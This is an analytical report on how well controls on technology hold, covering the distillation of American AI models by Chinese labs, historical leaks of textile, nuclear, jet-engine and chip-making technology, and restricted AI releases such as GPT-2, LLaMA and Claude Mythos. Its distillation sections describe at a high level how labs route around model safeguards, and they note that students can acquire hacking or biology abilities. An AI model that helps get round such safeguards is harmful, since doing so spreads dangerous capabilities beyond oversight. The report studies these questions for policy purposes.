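Anthropic's controls protected its best models from Zhipu, but Zhipu still had other models to learn hacking from. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned instead to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. At the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled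 Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### Replies and disputed evidence

China's commerce ministry said the American accusations were groundless and called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. It also threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its research. An American official quoted by AsiaOne said that Chinese officials at a July meeting in Chengdu had been open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no concrete commitments.

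The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) records a White House memorandum on the issue in April and an investigation in July, when the Treasury Secretary also raised the possibility of sanctions. OpenAI had suspended users linked to Alibaba in June. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six companies, calls distillation the core of their strategy, and recommends that American developers share information and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

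Anthropic's reports are better evidence than the advisory. The company has an interest, since it competes with the firms it accuses and supports limits on their chip supply. But it has records of the traffic, and it explains how it traced the accounts, in Moonshot's case partly through details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

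The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers had objected in July that there was no evidence of distillation and pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

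Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3. When Moonshot presented K3 on 20 July, Fable had been on sale for only about three weeks in total, because it was suspended in June. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for some final training, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, possibly including older Claude models.

Outsiders have also tried to trace distillation by looking for words and phrases that two models both overuse. One such analysis suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's answers to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how to interpret this, partly because people have suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

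### Why the number of exchanges matters

In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the much larger collections at Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would then total 130 to 325 billion tokens. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of worked answers to train Olmo 3, an open-weight model. MiniMax would therefore have several times the data needed for an entire training stage, and could discard most of it and keep the best.

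On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Even a small collection like this can greatly improve a weak student model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 written examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Lambert is probably still right about the 150,000 exchanges, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and used Claude partly to grade answers. His assessment did not cover the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted in two weeks.

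Epoch AI collected the results of DeepSeek's own distillation, which show how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can keep. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Size here means the number of weights a model uses at a time.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
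| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the easier mathematics test, even the smallest student kept most of the teacher's score. On AIME it kept little more than a third. Its GPQA score was only about nine points better than guessing, since each question has four options. The largest student did well on all three, but it was nearly as big as the teacher by this measure. (R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so the student was still far cheaper to store.)

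An attacker may need only one skill, and Epoch AI expects distillation to bring much bigger savings to someone who wants a narrow capability than to someone who wants to match a frontier model at everything. A developer also can't prevent misuse just by having its model refuse dangerous questions. A student model doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could help the student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning carries over.

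### How much of the catching up it explains

Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models also seem only slightly worse than the models they were distilled from, despite being several times smaller. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its mini version just 56% of the time, although the mini models do less well on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

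A saving of this size could explain why Chinese models trail by an average of only seven months. On the earlier assumption that everyone's compute quadruples each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 20 months. If distillation made its compute four times as effective, it would trail by about eight. But any other improvement that saved as much compute would shorten the lag by the same amount, so the similar figures don't show that distillation was responsible.

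An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and also pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert argued in August that distillation was becoming less important because it contributes mainly to the stage before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance. He still expected distillation to help a company entering a new field, such as research-level physics, where it has few good examples of its own. He also pointed out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A smaller model's answers may suit the student's training better, and open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers.

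Beren goes further and doubts that cutting Chinese companies off from American models would hamper them much. American companies pay experts to write out their reasoning, and Beren thinks Chinese companies distil mostly because it is cheaper than hiring their own experts. Both critics know the work first-hand, but they have also built models with other models' outputs, so they have some reason to defend the practice.

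A delay at Zhipu in late 2026 is a rough test of whether a company can limit what outsiders learn from its model's outputs. According to Reuters sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu still hoped to release the model by the end of the year until a new American rule of 19 November limited its access to advanced chips abroad, which could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

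By this account, the safeguards delayed Zhipu by about a month, and the chip rule may delay it by several more. If the safeguards were only part of the reason for the first delay, their effect was smaller. But the account comes from one person and covers one model, and a late release doesn't show how good the model is. Zhipu might have released a worse version of GLM-5.5 on time. Since American companies and the government tightened their restrictions in the same few months, it will be even harder to tell which of them caused future delays.

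### Catching up and overtaking

A distiller can't begin until it has access to the teacher model, and then it has to train its own. By the time its model matches the teacher, the leading company may have finished a successor that only its own staff can use. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that companies that rely too heavily on distillation may end up waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

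A student can still beat its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, and he attributes much of Sonnet's quality to distillation from Opus. A student can keep improving through reinforcement learning after it has learned everything useful from the teacher's answers. So a follower might use distillation to get within a few months of the leader and then overtake it, but to overtake it the follower would need a better method of its own and enough compute to use it.

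### Selling access or withholding it

A company that sells access to a model can't easily stop competitors from learning from its outputs. Raising the price wouldn't help. If a million tokens cost $15, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost between $2 million and $5 million. At ten times the price, the exchanges might still have been worth buying for a company that would otherwise have to pay experts or rent more chips, but most ordinary customers would have left.

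The law gives AI developers limited help against this kind of copying. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that the law is unsettled on whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets once someone has systematically extracted them. Charges over fraudulent accounts might fit better, but American courts can do little to people in China. The article recommends escalating sanctions on the companies responsible. Some Chinese firms also have legitimate access to American AI services. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google have sold services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current export law allows.

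The company can make it harder for outsiders to train their own models on its model's outputs. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, encrypts the original, and asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. But hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to check how the model reached an answer.

Altering the answers to suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommend, could do more damage to honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 other accounts, so more than nine in ten of the accounts getting altered answers would belong to honest customers. Those customers would probably include safety researchers, because they often send thousands of similar prompts about one narrow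 ability, which is the pattern Anthropic looks for. A researcher who didn't know about the alterations could publish false results about the model.

A company could instead keep the model for its own products or for a few vetted customers. It would lose revenue that it needs for chips and research, and few outsiders could look for faults that its own staff had missed. It might gain little, because distillers would move to another company's model, as Zhipu did. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop selling API access to other developers. Restricting access makes more sense if the model has an ability that no other available model has, because distillers could not then get that ability by switching models.

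How much a company should sacrifice depends on how much distillation speeds up its rivals, which an experiment could measure. A research institute with no plans to sell a model would train several copies of the same starting model. One copy would learn from a frontier model's answers, with the owner's permission, and another from the answers of the best open-weight model. A third would learn from human experts and from its own best attempts. All three would get the same budget and the same amount of reinforcement learning. The institute would repeat the frontier-model training with 150,000, one million and 13 million exchanges. It would then use problems written after the training ended to test every copy as it was before and after reinforcement learning.

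If the differences largely disappeared after reinforcement learning, Lambert and Beren would be right that distillation is becoming less valuable. If they persisted, the institute could convert them into months by checking when earlier models had reached the same scores. By the rough calculation above, Chinese companies have made up 13 of the 20 months that their lack of compute would set them back. If the copy without a teacher ended up three months behind the one with a frontier teacher, distillation would account for three of those 13 months, or a little under a quarter. If the copy with an open-weight teacher was only one month behind, a company that withheld its frontier model would delay a distiller by about a month.

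## Industrial and nuclear technologies: which controls failed and which held

Most leaks from AI companies are too recent for anyone to know how much damage they will do. Older technologies have longer histories, so we can compare who tried to control each one, what methods they used, how the technology reached others, how long it took to make a working copy, and what the copier still lacked.

### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

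Eighteenth-century Britain had the best machines for making cloth, and its government tried to keep both the machines and the people who understood them in the country. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Recruiting workers for foreign employers was also a crime, and a 1785 law for Ireland set a £500 fine and a year in prison for luring a textile worker abroad. Mill owners built high walls and gatehouses, and many refused to admit strangers.

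Americans particularly wanted the water frame, a cotton-spinning machine that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, was trying to start a mill, but according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*, all his firm's attempts failed. Samuel Slater had learned the business at a Derbyshire mill. Jeremy reports that he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York disguised as a farmer. He had memorized the design, so customs officers could not have found it by searching his trunk.

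In December 1789, Slater offered Brown his services in a letter quoted in Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*. Brown promised him all the profits. The mill produced its first yarn on 20 December 1790, and by 1815 Rhode Island had 167 textile mills.

Machines that arrived without a skilled worker were much less useful. In 1783 a spinning mule reached Philadelphia from England, but Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a simpler machine, could not put it together. William Pollard, who sought an American patent in 1790, based his design on Arkwright's but apparently used two pairs of rollers to draw out the cotton instead of Arkwright's four. Jeremy thinks this would have seriously limited what the machine could do.

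By the 1820s, British experts disagreed about whether foreigners still needed British workers. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers told Parliament that the French could copy the machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manchester manufacturers replied that the French would need a full-size machine to copy. The millwright William Fairbairn thought the French had English machines but could not get them to work. Maudslay had developed precise tools for cutting metal, and Jeremy suggests that he overestimated rivals who did not yet have them.

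Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last controls on machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes a policy that had become contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post summarising Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Some French employers sent their British workers home to fetch the latest machines and recruit more people.

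The United States got its first successful water-powered cotton mill 21 years after Arkwright's patent, but the delay was not all due to the ban. Americans spent eight of those years at war with Britain and had little money for factories. Britain also kept far more than it lost, because Slater took only his knowledge of one set of machines, and the workshops that were already improving them stayed in Britain.

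### Spies and the Soviet bomb

The United States tried to control the atomic bomb by keeping its design secret and, together with Britain, by cornering the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the Manhattan Project's spies, explains how one leak weakened both controls. The simplest bomb needs highly enriched uranium, which would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to make from its poor ore. But the same ore was good enough for producing plutonium, and Soviet intelligence got the design of the American plutonium bomb from two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

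Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Soviet scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, and getting the bomb design from two people reassured them that it was not an American trick.

Counterintelligence was weak partly because the FBI and army intelligence, which shared the work, were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also worried a good deal that Congress would discover its cost. Many of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, so excluding everyone who did would have meant losing people the project needed.

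The US government itself gave away some useful information. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, partly to show former employees what they could and couldn't talk about. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for new staff.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying on the American program saved the Soviets two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats Holloway's figure as an informed guess but finds it believable, since checking a design is usually easier than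 inventing one.

Holloway's figure covers only the part of the acceleration that came from spying. Even without spies, Stalin would have known about Hiroshima, and his engineers would have had the Smyth Report. Nobody knows when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the United States had never built one.

A difference of two years in when the Soviet Union got nuclear weapons may have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

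### Centrifuge designs from a subcontractor

In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, which used gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He should not have seen the most sensitive designs, but he spoke German, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating documents on an advanced German centrifuge.

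Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers, which were just as useful. Pakistan then bought what it needed from ordinary European companies. A Dutch firm supplied thousands of hardened steel tubes, Swiss firms supplied vacuum valves and other equipment, and a British subsidiary of an American company sold inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed. Export rules did not yet cover many of these parts, and some sellers saw no reason to refuse the orders.

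Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, less than three years after Khan left, and could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s. A Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him the summons. Ruud Lubbers, Dutch economics minister in the 1970s, later said the Netherlands could have arrested him in 1975 but that the CIA had asked to keep watching him.

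Khan and his associates later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran bought designs and sample parts in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

Using similar designs, Pakistan enriched uranium in under three years, Iran took nearly two decades and Libya never succeeded. This fits the view that a buyer of plans and parts still needs skilled people. But Iran was also at war for a year after the purchase and later suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure, and Libya had few engineers of any kind.

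Urenco kept its commercial lead because it went on to develop centrifuges far more productive than the ones Khan copied. That lead did not help the governments that had wanted to stop Pakistan from building a bomb, because Pakistan did not need the best machines. This is consistent with Kemp's argument about crude centrifuges.

### Jet engines, easy and hard

The Nene was one of the most powerful jet engines in the world when Rolls-Royce first ran it in 1944. In 1946 the British government let the company sell it to the Soviet Union, reportedly in return for a promise not to use it militarily. Britain needed the money, and some ministers hoped for good relations with Moscow. Over the next year or so the Soviet Union bought about 55 engines, some of them Derwents, a smaller model.

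Soviet engineers measured the parts, analysed the metals and had their own version, the RD-45, in production within about two years of the sale. They had the most trouble with the alloy for the turbine blades, which have to spin at high speed in very hot gas, and early copies wore out quickly. A prototype of the MiG-15 fighter flew with a Nene in December 1947. By November 1950, MiG-15s with copied engines were fighting American aircraft over Korea.

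Rolls-Royce's sale of Nene engines probably saved the Soviet Union a few years. The engineer Arkhip Lyulka already had a Soviet jet engine, which passed its official tests in 1947, but it had little more than half the Nene's thrust. Once the Nenes had left the country, Rolls-Royce could not enforce the Soviet promise. But the company kept its ability to design new engines, and by 1947 it was running the more advanced Avon.

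Copying a modern fighter engine is much harder. Its turbine blades operate in gas hotter than their melting point. They survive because air cools them through narrow internal channels, and because the manufacturer casts each blade as a single crystal, without the boundaries where hot metal weakens. An engineer can measure a finished blade and find out what metals it contains, but can't tell from it how fast the mould moved through the furnace or how many failed blades the manufacturer threw away before getting the process right.

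A few Western companies guard these methods as trade secrets, and their governments license exports. Chinese engineers have still been able to study whole foreign engines since the 1980s, including hundreds of Russian ones that China bought for its fighters. China has also tried espionage. In 2022 an American court sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for plotting to steal aviation secrets, including GE's methods for making fan blades from composite materials.

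China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s. It started to rely on the engine in twin-engined fighters around 2010, but most of its single-engined J-10s, which can't stay in the air if the engine fails, had Russian engines until about 2020. The American F110, a roughly comparable engine, entered service in 1986, so China lagged by about 25 to 35 years. Part of the lag may have been China's own choice, since it could buy good engines from Russia and so had less reason to hurry.

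Airliner engines give the supplier another kind of control, because a buyer that can't make its own depends on continued deliveries. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran. In 2025 the US government suspended exports of these engines for about a month. China's aircraft industry still needed its foreign supplier after four decades of studying jet engines, whereas the Soviet Union stopped depending on Rolls-Royce within two years because the Nene was a simpler engine.

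### ASML's chip-making machines

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes commercial EUV machines. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Extremely precise mirrors direct the light onto the silicon in a vacuum. The machine weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million.

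*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each EUV lithography machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML, which makes the machines, relies on 5,100 suppliers. Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics, says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. ASML also restricts knowledge of EUV to selected employees. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, and ASML says it has never sold one there.

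Former ASML engineers nonetheless completed a Chinese prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. It filled nearly a whole factory floor because the team had failed to make it as compact as ASML's machine.

The two people said reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML's former staff. The project particularly sought recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had the knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints. At least one recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. The government offered experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, according to policy documents from 2019. Lin Nan, who once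 headed ASML's light-source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. Around 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera above each desk recorded the work. Such recordings can let others study tacit knowledge.

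ASML had little legal power to stop any of this. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce abroad, and European privacy law limits how far the company can track former employees. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to operate in Beijing with government support.

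Above all, the project lacked optics as good as those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

By late 2026 nobody had reported chips made with a Chinese EUV machine. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source that produced just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts commercial use of that source three to five years away. ASML needed about 250 watts before its customers could make chips in large numbers.

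*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. That possible motive is a good reason to distrust a public demonstration, but it gives less reason to doubt the Shenzhen prototype, which China had kept secret.

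China is further along with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Stanciuc (2026), *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses. Salvaged or diverted lenses may be enough for a handful of machines, but a factory that needs hundreds would need a regular supplier.

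The forecasts for EUV differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A prototype that prints a few good chips would meet the government's target for 2028. Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial production, and take the late 2030s as their starting point. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but its customers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019.

We can check the later date against Mansfield and colleagues' finding that imitators of ordinary products take, on average, 70% as long as the original developer. In September 2026 an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* put China about 15 years short of the point where ASML began commercial production. China would reach that point in 2041 at ASML's pace, or in early 2037 if it needs only 70% as long. This estimate and the one by Low and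 colleagues both depend heavily on one company's history, so either could easily be wrong by five years.

The export ban explains only part of ASML's lead. Its Japanese competitor Nikon faced no such ban, had decades of experience in lithography and built its own EUV prototypes, but gave up on EUV. The ban has mattered because China could otherwise have bought the machines, both to make chips with and to take apart.

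### The cases side by side

The times below start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Technology | Who controlled it, and how | How it got out | Time to a working copy | What the copier still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water frame | British government and mill owners: bans on emigration and exports, closed mills | A skilled worker emigrated | 21 years from the patent, one from Slater's offer | Britain's machine builders |
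| Atomic bomb | US government: secrecy and control of uranium ore | Spies, helped by an official report | 4 years from the first American test | An industry to make the material, which it had to build |
| Nene engine | Rolls-Royce and the British government: a promise of civilian use | Sold openly | About 2 years from the sale | Durable turbine blades, at first |
| Urenco centrifuge | Urenco, its partners and three governments: secrecy | A subcontractor's employee, then ordinary suppliers | Under 3 years from Khan's departure | Later, more productive designs |
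| Modern fighter engines | A few companies and their governments: trade secrets and export licences | Purchased engines and espionage | About 25 to 35 years | Methods for making reliable blades |
| EUV machines | ASML, its suppliers and governments: secrecy, exclusive supply and an export ban | Former staff and second-hand parts | No chips yet, seven years after commercial production began | Precise optics and a powerful light source |

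### Why famous cases mislead

Four of these six controls failed within a few years of the decisive leak or sale, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of all controls fail. Historians write about Slater and Fuchs because they succeeded. A company that keeps a process secret for 40 years and then stops using it may leave historians nothing to write about.

This can distort the picture badly. Suppose 100 companies each have a secret, and 30 of the secrets leak. If historians hear of half the leaks but only one in twenty of the secrets that stayed safe, they will know of 15 leaks and three or four successes. Leaks will make up about 80% of the known cases, although 70% of the secrets stayed safe.

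Some secrets that look safe have also leaked without anyone noticing. The public did not learn of Ted Hall's spying until 1995, half a century after he gave away the bomb design. If such leaks are common, the record makes control look more successful than it was. We don't know which of the two errors is larger.

Keeping a technology secret does not stop others from inventing it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not disclose it until 1997, and there is no sign that anyone leaked it. But in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the same method and published it, ending GCHQ's lead after four years.

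A fairer study would choose its cases before their outcomes were known. Researchers could take every technology on a Western export-control list from 1980 and find out when the Soviet Union and China first had a working equivalent of each. This method would still miss some secret programmes, but it would include the mundane technologies that nobody stole.

The cases are also better evidence about governments than about companies. Unlike a company, a government can close a port, buy up uranium ore or imprison a spy. Without legal backing, ASML could not have stopped another firm from reselling its machines to China. Companies and governments may also want different things. China provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, so the company would lose a lot of money if the controls on its older machines became much stricter. But a company can always refuse to sell, and Rolls-Royce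 could have kept the Nene from the Soviet Union by doing so.

### What the long leads have in common

Modern jet engines and EUV machines depend on many specialised suppliers. Anyone copying one has to match every critical part, because one bad part can spoil the machine. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, photomask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) and vacuum environment of an EUV machine each needed around ten years of research and gradual improvement. Suppose a machine has ten such parts, and a well-funded team has an 80% chance of mastering each within a decade. If the chances are independent, the team has an 11% chance of mastering all ten in that time.

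Having many suppliers protects a company only if they won't sell to its rivals. Urenco also had specialised suppliers, but Khan could order from some of the same firms. Zeiss has much more reason to stay loyal, because ASML is its only customer for these optics and owns part of the business that makes them. A company that wants a long lead may therefore be better protected by exclusive contracts with a few irreplaceable suppliers than by thousands of ordinary ones.

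A physical bottleneck helps as long as there is no way around it. The Soviet Union got around its shortage of good uranium ore by making plutonium. Chinese chipmakers can partly get around their lack of EUV machines by printing the same layer several times with DUV machines, but this is slower and, according to Low and colleagues, gets them only as far as the generation of chips that the leading manufacturer began making in 2018.

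Tacit knowledge is harder to rely on, because people can take it with them. It protected the water frame until Slater left, and ASML's former engineers made the Shenzhen prototype possible. Tacit knowledge gives a longer lead when it is spread across many organisations. One man could know enough to build a spinning mill, but ASML's retired engineers could not bring everything Zeiss knows about polishing mirrors.

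Both long leads in the table are also in products that must work reliably for thousands of hours. An airline can't use an engine that often fails, and a chip factory that ruins most of its chips loses money.

The chips used to train frontier models depend on ASML's EUV machines, so the difficulty of copying those machines also slows China's AI companies. But it doesn't protect a finished model, which a thief can copy as a file.

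## AI models released under restriction, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI developers have tried several times to control a finished model by choosing who could have it. OpenAI kept one model to itself for six months before outsiders built their own, and Meta lost control of another within a week. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a much more dangerous model, and ran into trouble with the US government as well as with rivals.

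### GPT-2 and LLaMA

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released one with 124 million. It planned to release larger versions in stages and look for misuse between releases.

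Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own model with 1.5 billion weights on 22 August, before OpenAI released its version. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had not released its training text but had explained in its paper that the text came from web pages Reddit users had recommended, so they collected similar pages. For the code, they adapted Grover, the fake-news model from the University of Washington. They reasoned that plenty of other people could do the same. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a founder of Conjecture, had made a weaker copy earlier that summer but decided not to release it.

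OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A close equivalent had already been publicly available to download for more than ten weeks. OpenAI's lead was short because it had published its method and withheld only the weights. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, since GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than the company had feared.

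Meta tried a different kind of restriction with LLaMA, a set of language models it announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights for non-commercial use only, and Meta decided case by case who would get them. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. By mid-March, programmers had run a small version on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned one into a chatbot for under $600, partly by distillation. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses.

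OpenAI lost its lead when others rebuilt its model. Meta gave a full copy of its model to everyone it approved, and lost control because one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to leak it. In 2026, Anthropic avoided both mistakes by publishing little about how it had trained Mythos Preview and by letting customers use the model without giving them the weights.

### Two months of restricted access

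| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives about 50 organisations access |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general sale and offers Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | A US export order leads Anthropic to switch off both new models |
| 16 June | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2 with open weights |
| 26 June | The US government lets some organisations use Mythos 5 again |
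| 30 June | The US government ends the order, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3, holds back the weights for two weeks, then releases them |
| October | Attackers exploit flaws in PHP that AI had found |

Mythos Preview was a real advance, though mainly in building exploits rather than in finding flaws. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw in a program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

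It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access scheme, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so its partners may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

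OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI estimated that it was two to three months ahead of the trend, about level with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview but well behind the version that Glasswing partners received. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles.

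Nobody can train such a model in 16 days, so OpenAI must already have been close to having one. This is like the earlier example in which the developer succeeds in month 12 and a rival is on course to succeed in month 13. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have delayed OpenAI, and the announcement can hardly have sped it up.

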